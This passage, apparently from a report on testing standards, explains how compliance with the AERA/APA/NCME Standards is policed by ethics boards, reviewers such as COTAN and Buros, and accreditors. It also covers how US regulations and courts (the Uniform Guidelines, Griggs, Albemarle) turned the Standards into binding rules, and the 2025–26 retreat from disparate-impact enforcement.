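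Simple statistics can also make poor scoring look good. Lee Cronbach, who chaired the 1954 committee, gave an example in a mid-1990s essay published by the National Academies. Two scorers agreed on 60% of students' answers, which the people in charge might have called accurate. But a second scorer who gave everyone a 3 without reading anything would have agreed 45% of the time, because 45% of the students had received a 3.

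Cronbach's committee had also rejected a proposal for a seal of approval. He explained that any test has many possible uses and that a seal could not show which were sound. He also worried that certifying a test for one use would discourage people from trying others. George Madaus, a testing researcher, had argued that the standards should be enforceable, but Cronbach doubted that anyone could write rules "definite enough to be enforceable yet general enough to apply" across even a limited area of testing.

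Before 1999, committees labeled each standard, which gave readers some help with priorities. In the 1985 edition, "primary" standards were those that every test should meet before use unless there was a sound professional reason not to. "Secondary" standards were goals that might be out of reach in many settings, and "conditional" standards could be primary for one use and secondary for another. The 1999 committee dropped the labels and instead described in the text when each standard applies. Since then, a critic of the electrician exam, who could once have pointed to an unmet primary standard, has had to argue that the standard matters for this exam, and the developer can answer that its professional judgment was different.

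The 2014 edition restored a little structure by opening each chapter in the first part with an overarching standard, such as 1.0, but the book is still difficult for anyone without training. The Center for Assessment (2016) warned that it would be "a heavy lift for many," just as a new federal education law was giving states and school districts more control over their choice of tests. Marion argues that neither the 2014 edition nor most leading theorists explain how to weigh the separate pieces of evidence and reach an overall judgment, so even experts have little guidance on that step.

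Others have tried to make the standards easier to apply. In *Checklist for Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, Cizek, Germuth and colleagues turned the relevant requirements into a list for licensing and certification exams, but they warn that a program can satisfy every item without being successful. Buros' *Standards for Accreditation of Testing Programs* (2017) condenses the book for organizations that want the center's accreditation. Buros reviewers judge each program as a whole, and a program can pass without meeting every standard.

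An outsider can therefore check some parts of compliance much more easily than others. It takes a few minutes to see whether the developer of the electrician exam reported the SEM near the cut score, or described the experts who approved the questions. A specialist has to judge whether an SEM of 4 is small enough, or whether those experts' approval is enough evidence for licensing people, and two specialists may disagree.

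## How the testing profession polices itself

AERA, APA and NCME acknowledged in their lawsuit against Public.Resource.Org that the Standards include no way to enforce them against those who build or use tests. They described the text as a set of best practices, written without any request from a government, and said none of them had asked an agency to put it into a regulation. The closest any of them came was in 2001, when APA wrote letters supporting a Senate proposal on high-stakes school tests, part of which would have required states to comply with the Standards. APA said it had supported the aim of better tests but had not campaigned for that requirement. Congress never enacted the requirement.

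The Buros Center for Testing lists 31 standards, codes and guidelines on testing, dating from 1990 to 2022. Far fewer organizations check whether anyone follows them, and each can act against only some of the people involved in a test.

### Ethics codes and licensing boards

APA's ethics code for its members requires psychologists who develop tests to use appropriate psychometric procedures and current knowledge to design and validate them and to reduce bias. The *APA Ethical Standards Cheat Sheet* from SIOP, the society for workplace psychologists, reproduces this rule. The code's section on assessment, *Standard 9* (2014), also requires psychologists to point out significant limitations when they interpret results. A psychologist who built the electrician exam without checking whether its English was too hard could therefore face an ethics complaint.

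APA itself would probably not hear the complaint. In 2018 it announced that it would accept complaints against members "only if there is no alternative forum to hear the complaint," because it lacks the investigative powers of government bodies. That July, the psychologist Kenneth Pope (2018) argued in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints* that the other forum may apply different rules or have an interest in the result. A complaint against a psychologist who works for a company could end up with the company's own human resources department.

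A state licensing board usually handles disciplinary cases against licensed psychologists, and it can suspend or revoke a license. Some boards enforce APA's rules directly. Section 2936 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the state's psychology board to apply the APA code as the accepted standard of care in disciplinary cases, and Georgia's *Rule 510-4-02* reproduces parts of the code. Pope pointed out that many other states had not adopted the current version.

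Psychology boards seldom cite poor testing when they discipline someone. The association of psychology boards in the United States and Canada, ASPPB (2026), recorded 812 disciplinary actions from 2021 to 2025. Substandard testing or assessment was among the ten most common reasons in only two of those years, with nine mentions in 2022 and six in 2024. Even if it just missed the list in the other three years, boards would have cited it at most 36 times, in about 4% of actions. They may have recorded some testing failures as negligence or incompetence, so the real share could be higher. Clients also can't easily complain about a test when they have no way of knowing that the score was wrong.

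Other professional bodies wait for the boards to act. The National Register, which lists qualified psychologists, says on its *Public Information* page that it does not investigate complaints about their conduct and relies on findings by boards, courts and similar bodies.

Boards and ethics committees also judge only individuals. If California revoked the license of the psychologist who designed the electrician exam, the company could keep selling the exam. Many test developers trained in education or statistics and don't have a psychology license.

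### Limits on who may buy a test

Publishers use qualification levels to restrict who can buy many psychological tests. APA described three levels in the early 1950s and later dropped them from the Standards, but many publishers still use a version of them. Typically, anyone can buy a level A test. Level B requires a relevant degree or professional credential, plus some training in assessment. Level C, which covers many individual intelligence tests, requires advanced training, often a doctorate or a license to practice. The publisher's staff check the buyer's credentials and can refuse the sale.

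Purchaser levels are one of the few controls that work before a test does any harm. They also fit the rule in *Standard 9* against promoting the use of assessments by unqualified people. But a degree shows only that the buyer once studied testing. The publisher does not watch the buyer give the test, and it loses a sale each time it turns someone away. Purchaser levels also don't address the quality of the test, so a publisher can still sell a badly validated level C test to people with doctorates.

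### Reviews, audits and accreditation

The *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which Oscar Buros started in 1938, is still the main source of independent test reviews in the United States. The Buros Center usually asks two specialists to review each test from its materials and technical documentation. *The Dutch Review Process for Evaluating the Quality of Psychological Tests* (Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues, 2010) reports that the series had published thousands of comprehensive and "rather holistic" reviews over more than 70 years. A bad review can reduce a publisher's sales, but only if buyers read it, and it doesn't take the test off the market.

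The yearbook covers tests that are commercially available in English. An exam that a company writes for one licensing board is not for sale, so the yearbook would not help the electricians. Since the late 1990s the center has also declined to review tests without enough documentation of their technical quality. This spares reviewers from writing about products with no evidence behind them, but it also lets a publisher avoid a bad review by not documenting its test.

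Some publishers check their own work. Educational Testing Service adopted corporate standards for quality and fairness in 1981, intended to be consistent with the joint Standards, and set up regular audits. Employees who don't work on a testing program examine its documentation, and its managers have to correct any failings. These auditors can see confidential material that an outside reviewer would rarely get, and they can find problems early enough to fix them. But they work for the company whose tests they judge, and the public doesn't normally see their findings. The audits also don't affect competitors that have no such program.

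In accreditation, an outside body reviews a testing program or the organization that runs it. The practice is most developed for certification exams, which lead to a credential that workers usually choose to earn, unlike a mandatory license. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits individual certification programs. Its reviewers look at how the program studied the job, wrote the exam, set the passing score and estimated reliability. ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organizations that certify people, covers their management and impartiality as well as their exams. National accreditation bodies assess organizations against the standard and check them periodically afterward.

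Either kind of accreditor can refuse or withdraw its approval. This matters most when someone else requires accreditation, as the US Defense Department has done for the cybersecurity certifications its staff may use. A program with no such customers can decline to apply. Applicants pay fees, so an accreditor that became much stricter could lose income. A program can also meet the requirements without showing that its certificate holders do the job better than people without the certificate.

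### COTAN's published ratings

The Dutch system comes closest to a public inspection of tests. In 1959 the Dutch Association of Psychologists (NIP) set up a committee on testing, known as COTAN. Evers and colleagues, who were all COTAN members, explain that the Netherlands had no specific legislation on test quality or on who could use tests. COTAN therefore decided to improve testing by publishing information. It described 247 tests in 1961 and began grading them from A to F in 1969. Two tests could earn the same grade for different reasons, however, so in 1980 COTAN replaced the single grade with separate ratings based on the 1974 edition of the Standards.

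COTAN now rates a test as "insufficient," "sufficient" or "good" on seven criteria:

- the theoretical basis of the test
- the quality of the test materials
- the manual
- the norms, which are the reference scores or cut scores that give a result its meaning
- reliability
- construct validity, or whether the test measures what its developer intended
- criterion validity, or whether scores predict something outside the test, such as job performance

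Unlike the Standards, the Dutch system has numerical minimums. For a test used in important decisions about individuals, such as hiring, reliability below 0.80 is insufficient and reliability above 0.90 is good. The electrician exam's reliability of 0.84 would be sufficient. A norm group for such decisions needs at least 300 people, or over 400 for the top rating, although some statistical methods allow smaller groups. COTAN warns users when norms are more than 15 years old and rates them insufficient after 20 years unless the developer shows that they still hold.

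COTAN's rating manual, *COTAN review system for evaluating test quality* (Evers, Lucassen and colleagues, 2009), concedes that these limits are partly arbitrary, since there is no decisive scientific argument for any particular value and a test just below a limit is hard to distinguish from one just above it. COTAN accepts this because fixed limits make it more likely that reviewers will treat all tests alike. Reliability also depends on how much the test takers differ, a problem that led the American committees to avoid minimums. The manual partly addresses this problem. It asks developers to calculate reliability for the norm group or a comparable one, and it lets reviewers lower the rating if the sample was too varied.

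Missing evidence counts against a test. If nobody has studied a test's reliability, COTAN rates it insufficient, just as it would if a study had gone badly. Evers and colleagues justify this by placing the burden of proof on the developer. Since 1992 COTAN has added a short explanation to each insufficient rating, so buyers can tell a promising new test from one that has failed.

COTAN collects the materials for any test that meets its conditions for inclusion, whether or not the publisher has applied for a rating, and sends them to two anonymous reviewers who work independently. The reviewers must agree on the final ratings, with a third reviewer if necessary. The developer can respond before publication, but Evers and colleagues report that this changes the outcome in fewer than 5% of cases. If a publisher applies for a rating, NIP's contract terms, the *Algemene Voorwaarden COTAN* (2014),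 require COTAN to publish it even if it is poor. The publisher may see the rating first but has no say in it.

On January 7, 2021, for example, COTAN published its rating of COTAPP, a computerized test of mental functions, and found both its reliability and its validity insufficient. A week later the test's developers replied in *Zorgen over de COTAN-beoordelingsprocedure voor het neuropsychologisch testgebruik* (2021), arguing that COTAN's criteria were unsuitable for neuropsychological tests. The objection may have merit, since one rating system has to cover school exams, personality questionnaires and tests for brain damage. Psychologists could read both the rating and the objection before deciding whether to use the test.

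COTAN cannot ban a test. Its influence comes from the many people who consult its ratings. Most Dutch psychology departments teach the system, some government institutions require the agencies they fund to use tests with sufficient ratings, and companies often ask for "COTAN-proof" tests when they invite bids. A psychologist who uses a test with an insufficient rating is expected to state why. NIP also hears complaints about its members' conduct. NIP's *Guidelines for the Use of Tests 2017* (2017) describes a 2016 case in which its disciplinary board upheld a complaint against a psychologist who had ruled out a diagnosis without reporting any grounds.

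### Dutch test quality from 1982 to 2009

Evers and colleagues compared the ratings of all Dutch tests on COTAN's list at four dates, leaving out research instruments and Belgian tests. They scored "insufficient" as 1, "sufficient" as 2 and "good" as 3. The average rose from 1.84 in 1982 (236 tests) to 1.94 in 1992, 2.01 in 2000 and 2.03 in 2009 (540 tests). The table shows the share of tests rated at least sufficient on each criterion.

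| Criterion | 1982 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical basis | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| Test materials | 82% (including the manual) | 92% | 92% |
| Manual | – | 72% | 77% |
| Norms | 29% | 39% | 42% |
| Reliability | 54% | 68% | 69% |
| Construct validity | 43% (all validity) | 65% | 66% |
| Criterion validity | – | 33% | 28% |

The fall in criterion validity ratings comes mostly from how COTAN counted. In 2009 it treated criterion validity as irrelevant for 12% of tests, mainly school tests that were not meant to predict anything. Among the rest, about 32% were rated at least sufficient, almost the same as in 2000.

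These figures support a modest claim for public ratings. Dutch tests did improve, but COTAN's role is uncertain because there is no comparison with a similar country that had no ratings. Evers and colleagues also credit better software, easier data collection and international guidelines. An earlier analysis by Evers found that the average had risen mainly because better tests replaced worse ones, and much less because developers improved existing tests. The ratings may have contributed by leading buyers to abandon poorly rated tests, but some of those tests would have gone out of use anyway. COTAN also changed its criteria over the period, so the averages are not exactly comparable.

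Most tests did well on materials and manuals, which a publisher can improve without collecting new data. Norms and criterion validity require data from hundreds of people, sometimes over several years, and most tests still failed on both after four decades of published ratings. Most tests that failed on criterion validity did so because nobody had done any research on it. Bad publicity was evidently not enough to make publishers pay for the most expensive studies.

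Even so, COTAN reviewed far more tests than its European counterparts. It carried out 878 evaluations between 1982 and 2010, including some repeats. By 2009 the British system, which began in 1990, had covered 70 tests. Germany and Norway, which had both started only a few years before 2009, had covered 13 and 8.

### Self-policing and its dependence on those it judges

Much of this work needs specialists. A civil servant could check that a manual contains a reliability figure, but it takes training to notice that the developer inflated the figure by choosing an unusually varied sample. A professional body already has members with that training. It can also change its rules without new legislation, as COTAN did in 2009 to deal with computer-based tests, and add new ratings to its database every month. The cost is low enough that a small country has kept such a system going for decades. Ratings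 may still be slow, since COTAN's contract terms set no deadline for them.

The weakness is that reviewers depend on the people they review. COTAN needs publishers to hand over test booklets, scoring keys and research, and it cannot rate a test if the developer refuses. The developer of a bad test can therefore refuse and go unrated, while one who cooperates but has no evidence gets a published "insufficient." Closing this loophole, which resembles the one in the Buros yearbook, would take either a law or buyers who refuse unrated tests.

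Experts and publishers also have close ties. Evers and colleagues argue that COTAN is independent because it has no formal relation with test publishers and no interest in the result of a review. Yet Boom, the company behind *De COTAN Documentatie is vernieuwd*, a guide to the ratings database, publishes the ratings and sells tests that COTAN rates. Reviewers may not judge their own tests or those of a direct colleague, but COTAN (2018) defines a direct colleague as someone with whom the reviewer works or consults on test construction, so a coworker who works on other things would not count. None of this shows that COTAN has favored anyone, and the large number of insufficient ratings suggests that it is willing to disappoint publishers. The American arrangements have less protection against such conflicts, which is one reason critics there have proposed an independent overseer.

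Outside buyers can make up for some of this, because a publisher that ignores a bad review may still want a contract. The Dutch defense ministry used that leverage in a tender for psychological assessments, many of them for armed military jobs. An annex to the tender, *Bijlage 18 Toelichting beoordeling testen en vragenlijsten COTAN of vergelijkbaar*, requires most of the tests to be at least sufficient on six of COTAN's criteria, or to have a signed statement of equivalent quality from an independent expert. It does not require the remaining criterion, criterion validity, even though the ministry says it wants good tests partly because they predict better.

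Dutch schools have a similar exception. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a regulation in the government gazette, lists the only tests that schools may use when they apply to place pupils in certain kinds of supported secondary education. New intelligence tests can be used once COTAN has rated them at least sufficient on the relevant criteria. But the list includes the Dutch version of the WISC-V, a children's intelligence test that came out in 2018 and still lacks enough research on criterion validity. The education ministry is disregarding that criterion for the WISC-V while the list is in force. It also extended the 15-year limit on norms for another intelligence test because some groups of pupils had too few alternatives. Schools may use that test for one last year while COTAN's rating of its replacement is pending.

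## How regulators turned the standards into binding rules

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hiring and promotion, but it allows employers to use a "professionally developed ability test" as long as they do not use it to discriminate. Congress did not define the phrase, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had to decide which tests qualified. It drew on rules the testing profession had already written.

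### Hiring guidelines that cite the Standards

In its first guidelines, issued in 1966, the EEOC took the phrase to mean a test that fairly measures the knowledge or skills a particular job requires. A test did not qualify just because someone who claimed expertise had written it. The 1970 guidelines also required employers to have data showing that scores predicted, or correlated with, important parts of the work. Employers had to collect the data by generally accepted methods, and the EEOC cited those in the 1966 edition of the Standards as its example.

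The EEOC called these documents guidelines because Title VII lets it write binding rules only about procedure. It used them to tell employers how it would judge a test, and courts gave them considerable weight. Other federal agencies preferred less strict requirements and issued their own in 1976, so an employer could meet one agency's requirements but not another's. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Labor and Justice departments settled the conflict with a single text, published in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

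Section 5C of the Uniform Guidelines names the 1974 edition as an example of the professional standards the Guidelines are meant to follow. The agencies repeated in their *Questions & Answers* that they wanted principles consistent with those psychologists generally accepted. But they did not ask every employer to meet those standards. According to the Labor Department's copy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an employer does not have to study a test's validity unless the test has an adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

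Agencies usually look for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, which appears in the EEOC's copy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). They compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Suppose an electrical contractor gives applicants a written test and hires 48 of 80 people in one group and 12 of 40 in another. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, a ratio of 0.5. Because that is below 0.8, the contractor has to justify the test or stop using it in this way. If the first group's rate stayed at 60%, the second group's rate would have to be at least 48%, which means hiring at least 20 of the 40.

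The ratio alone can mislead when few people apply. If the contractor had hired 3 of 5 people from one group and 3 of 10 from the other, the ratio would also be 0.5. But if six of the fifteen applicants were picked at random, the smaller group would do at least this well about 29% of the time. In the larger example, chance would produce such a gap only about 0.2% of the time. Under the Guidelines, agencies may therefore disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, or act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant. Agencies use the rule to decide when to ask for evidence. A test that fails the rule may still be lawful if the employer can show that the test measures what the job requires.

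The contractor could do this with evidence of criterion-related, content or construct validity, the categories from the 1974 edition. The agencies never updated the Guidelines to match later editions, and the Guidelines still mark some items in a validation report as "essential", a label much like the old ones in the Standards. Putting the profession's views into federal rules gave them force, but it also kept them in the rules after the profession had revised them.

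The Department of Education tried something similar for schools. In December 2000 its civil rights office published *The Use of Tests as Part of High-Stakes Decision-Making for Students*, which set out the 1999 edition's principles alongside federal civil rights law. The guide advised schools, for example, not to base a decision such as graduation on a single test score, but it created no new legal requirements. Four months later the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under the federal disparate-impact regulations for schools and other recipients of federal money. A student could still complain to the department, but the department would have to choose to act.

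### Federal money for states with acceptable tests

The department has more leverage over the tests that states give every year. A state that accepts Title I money, the main federal grant for schools with many poor children, must test students in reading and mathematics. Federal education law requires these tests to be valid and reliable for their purposes and consistent with "relevant, nationally recognized professional and technical testing standards." The law doesn't name an edition, so the department could start using the 2014 Standards in its 2015 guidance without waiting for Congress to amend it.

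The department checks compliance through peer review. The state sends in documents, and a panel of outside testing experts compares them with a list of requirements. The evidence typically includes:

- the plan for what each test covers, and a study of how well the questions match the state's curriculum standards
- evidence that questions call for the intended kind of thinking
- statistics on the structure of the test, its reliability and its measurement error
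- a report on how the state set its cut scores
- procedures for security, scoring, and students with disabilities or limited English

In its 2018 guide for states, the department asks for evidence from four of the five sources in the 2014 edition. It does not separately require evidence from the fifth, the consequences of testing, although in its 2004 guidance it asked states whether they had looked into intended and unintended consequences. A state can therefore pass without showing that its tests improve teaching, even if officials promised that the tests would.

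Under the 2018 guide, the experts advise the department, which decides whether a testing system meets, substantially meets, partially meets or does not meet the requirements. States with gaps get a list of the missing evidence and a chance to submit it. If the gaps are serious, the department can attach a condition to the state's grant, which puts the problem on record but doesn't stop the funding.

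It has occasionally gone further. In 2006, under an earlier set of ratings, it marked the testing systems of Maine and Nebraska "not approved" and announced that it would withhold a quarter of the money each state could spend on running Title I. Nebraska had let school districts develop their own tests, and in 2008 its legislature required statewide ones. The penalty was only roughly 0.25% of each state's grant, since states can generally keep about 1% for administration. A much larger cut would have been hard to carry out, because it would have taken money from poor children's schools for a mistake by state officials.

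Peer review also affects companies that never deal with the department. A state that needs approval can write the same requirements into its contract with a test developer. A company that cannot produce a reliability study may then lose the contract, even though no federal official has authority over the company. AERA, APA and NCME told the court in their copyright suit that testing companies could rely on the Standards in their bids instead of varying local rules.

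### Student aid and the 1999 edition

The department's rule on "ability to benefit" tests goes further and specifies which edition of the standards applies. Students without a high school diploma or an equivalent certificate can qualify for federal aid by passing one of these tests or completing six credit hours of college work. Colleges earn tuition from students who qualify, so they have a reason to want everyone to pass. The law therefore requires someone independent of the college to give the test.

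In *Proprietary Schools* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described how this safeguard had failed. GAO analysts posed as prospective students at a for-profit college and took the test. The supposedly independent administrator gave out answers to some of the questions. Someone then crossed out the analysts' answers and changed them so that the analysts passed. GAO also criticized the department for weak monitoring of the tests.

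The department responded with new regulations, which took effect in July 2011. Under 34 CFR 668.146, an approved test must "meet all standards for test construction" in the 1999 edition. Related provisions cite the same edition for tests in other languages, changes for students with disabilities, and computer-based tests. When AERA, APA and NCME sued Public.Resource.Org, it told the court that a member of the public had found wording from the 1985 edition in the department's draft. The department corrected the final rule to match the 1999 edition.

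Citing the Standards solved only part of the problem GAO had found. Better test construction might keep out tests with poor questions, but it cannot stop an administrator from reading out the answers, so the department needed separate rules on who could give the test and how publishers should look for suspicious scores. It also had to set a mark that people without diplomas must reach to pass, since the Standards don't contain one. The regulation sets it one standard deviation below the average score of high school graduates. If graduates' scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them would fail.

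The regulation makes "all" the standards for test construction mandatory but doesn't settle the professional judgments they leave open. Incorporating the standards by reference also ties the rule to one edition. The Office of the Federal Register, which approves these citations, limits each one to the version the agency submitted, so a new edition does not take effect until the agency amends its rule. Congress abolished the ability-to-benefit route in 2012 and restored it in 2014 for students in career programs. The department amended other parts of its ability-to-benefit rules in 2023 but kept the 1999 edition in this regulation, nine years after the profession had replaced it. Tying the rule to one edition protects publishers from changes that no federal official has reviewed, but it also means they may have to satisfy an edition that its sponsors tell them not to treat as current.

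### The lawsuit over free copies

A 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, tells federal agencies to use privately developed standards where they can. This spares agencies the work of writing their own rules and keeps the code of regulations shorter. But the regulation gives only the title of the book that contains the standards. In 2014, anyone who wanted to read what the ability-to-benefit rule required could buy the 1999 edition of that book or make an appointment at a federal reading room in Washington.

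Public.Resource.Org put a cover sheet on each standard it posted, explaining that the text was now part of the law. The three organizations sued in May 2014. The next month, the nonprofit took down its copies of the 1999 edition while the case continued. The organizations then filed the full text in court without sealing it, so anyone could download it from the federal court records system for $6.

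The legal dispute was about whether a private group keeps its copyright after an agency turns its text into a rule. The organizations were concerned about their sales income, while Public.Resource.Org argued that nobody should control access to the law. In 2017 a federal judge barred the nonprofit from posting the standards, ruling for the organizations and for three engineering and safety bodies that had brought a similar case. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set that decision aside in 2018 and told the judge to reconsider whether the posting was fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

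The testing organizations withdrew their lawsuit before the question was settled. In their *Statement by AERA, APA, and NCME on Withdrawal of Lawsuit Against Public.Resource.Org* (2020), they explained that they had decided to put the 1999 edition online for free, and so no longer objected to someone else doing it. They were still reviewing their policy on later editions. Five months later they released the 2014 edition for free as well, although no court had ordered them to.

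The other bodies continued the lawsuit and lost most of it. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that Public.Resource.Org's noncommercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. The judges gave weight to the nonprofit's aim of informing the public about the law, and they found the evidence of lost sales inconclusive. They did not hold that incorporation ends a copyright. A standards body can still sell its book after an agency adopts it, but it may have to compete with a free copy. A body that depends on sales has to plan for that competition.

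### The retreat from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy on the Uniform Guidelines changed direction in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible," as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on recipients of federal money. By March 2026 the Labor Department had sent the White House a rule cutting back protections for people in government programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

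The EEOC also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can have built-in biases. Without those investigations, an applicant with a complaint about a test has to find another agency or pay for a lawsuit.

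In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's approach was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, replied on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. In its view, employers should be liable only when a disparity points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that hiring tests are job-related, and an employer would only have to show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the test itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

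Other agencies moved quickly. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations. Its rule took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Also in July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the makeup of their workforce. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

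The EEOC plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines in two steps. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule on the validation requirements for November 2026, effective January 2027, and did not seek public comment on it first. A separate proposal would end the requirement to keep validation records and data on applicants' race and sex. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review. The EEOC's copy of the Guidelines stays in force until a final rule takes effect, and the agency has acknowledged that its withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply theirs.

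### The dispute over the Uniform Guidelines

The main constitutional objection is that disparate-impact rules push employers to discriminate by race to avoid a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city risked a disparate-impact claim if it used the results, but throwing them out would deny promotions to people who had earned them. The contractor who hired 48 of 80 applicants from one group and 12 of 40 from the other would face the same temptation, since it could raise the ratio by hiring eight more people from the second group regardless of their scores.

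The office argued that validation, which is supposed to resolve this dilemma by letting an employer with good evidence keep its test, requires evidence that is too hard to produce. It counted 34 essential items in the documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It also cited a legal scholar who called the requirements "incomprehensible" to a typical employer. The office rejected the idea that only employers with an adverse impact are affected, because an employer has to compare groups to find out whether it has one, and almost every hiring practice puts some group at a disadvantage.

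The burden is real, especially for a small company that has never hired a psychologist. But a competent researcher would record several of the items the office quotes anyway, such as how the employer measured job performance and whether it adjusted its statistics for a narrow range of scores. The 2014 edition of the Standards asks for much the same information without mentioning race. A contractor that left this information out would have trouble showing that its test worked.

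SIOP, the society for workplace psychologists, wants the government to keep the Guidelines, or at least replace them with a modern version that preserves their principles. In *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), it argues that without a common framework, merit becomes whatever an individual manager believes it to be. Its members would lose work if the requirement for validation studies disappeared, because employers pay them to do those studies.

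SIOP's economic argument is weaker. SIOP says that well-designed and validated selection methods can raise productivity by 20 to 50%, and warns that withdrawing the federal guidelines could cost the economy billions of dollars. The 2022 paper it cites is a reanalysis that lowered many earlier estimates of how well selection methods predict performance. Even if the figure is right, it measures the benefit of good tests, and companies that profit from good tests have a reason to keep using them without federal guidelines. The loss depends on how many employers would stop checking their tests, which SIOP does not estimate.

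Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI screening systems can reject qualified applicants for reasons that not even the employer can explain. Disparate-impact law lets those applicants challenge the result without proving that the employer intended to discriminate. Under the Justice Department's reading, they could still sue, but the employer could defend the system with a plausible business reason and might never have to show that the system's scores predict anything.

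Withdrawing the Guidelines would not by itself put that reading into effect. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and Crowell & Moring point out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims, and some states and cities are adding their own requirements, including bias audits of automated hiring tools. The National Law Review analysis therefore warns employers to keep their validation records. Employers would lose the federal instructions for defending a test but could still have to defend one, and a judge might use the same professional principles to evaluate their defense.

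The federal government has kept part of the old approach for its own hiring. The OPM rule still requires selection methods to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. These requirements apply whether or not a test affects groups differently, which addresses the complaint that validation forces employers to think about race. But under the old approach, officials asked for evidence of validity when they saw a gap in hiring rates. Without that prompt, an agency could use a poor test for years before anyone had a reason to check it.

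## How courts used the standards in hiring cases

An applicant who challenges a hiring test under Title VII does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim instead, which a court decides in up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that the test rejects a much larger share of one protected group than of another.
2. The employer has to show that the test is related to the job and meets a business need.
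3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying another selection method that would serve the employer as well, with a smaller gap between groups, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The electrical contractor who hired from one group at twice the rate of another would probably lose at the second step without evidence that the test scores reflect ability to do electrical work. Even with good evidence, the contractor could lose at the third step if a hands-on wiring test identified good electricians just as well and left a smaller gap between the groups' hiring rates.

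Most of the cases below were decided on the second step, so it matters who has to prove what. In 1989, the Supreme Court's *Wards Cove* decision shifted much of the burden of proof to the people suing. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which restored the earlier rule, according to a reference article by EBSCO, a research database company.

The Standards usually enter a case at the second step too. Judges look to the federal guidelines on hiring tests, which cite the Standards. Expert witnesses use the Standards to attack or defend a validation study, and judges occasionally cite them directly.

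### Griggs and the demand for job-related tests

Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in those other departments to pass two aptitude tests and hold a high school diploma. It soon allowed existing employees without a diploma to transfer if they passed tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

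The company had not studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work at the power station. A vice president testified that managers thought the requirements would generally improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well and getting promoted.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the company's diploma and test requirements were unlawful. The justices did not dispute a lower court's finding that the company had adopted them without meaning to discriminate. But they held that a requirement that excluded Black workers and had no demonstrated connection to the job was unlawful whatever the employer's intent. They wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract," and gave "great deference" to the EEOC's view that Title VII protects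 only job-related tests. Because Duke Power had no evidence that its requirements were related to the job, the Court did not have to decide how good such evidence must be.

### The faults in Albemarle's validation study

Albemarle Paper, which ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, brought a study to court. Four months before its trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to validate the two general ability tests it gave to job applicants. The psychologist spent half a day at the mill and left plant officials to run the study unsupervised. They compared 105 employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings of their work.

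In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court compared this study with the EEOC's 1970 guidelines and found four faults:

- The scores had a significant correlation with the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The company used the tests for all of them, and nobody had analyzed the jobs to see whether they required the same skills.
- Supervisors had to decide which of two employees did the better job, with no definition of "better." One supervisor might have valued speed and another obedience, so nobody could tell what the test scores were supposed to predict.
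- The study covered jobs near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, but the company used the tests to screen people for jobs at the bottom. A test that identifies good senior workers may say little about who can do a beginner's job, especially if most beginners take years to move up.
- The employees in the study were experienced and almost all white (four were Black). The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases Black.

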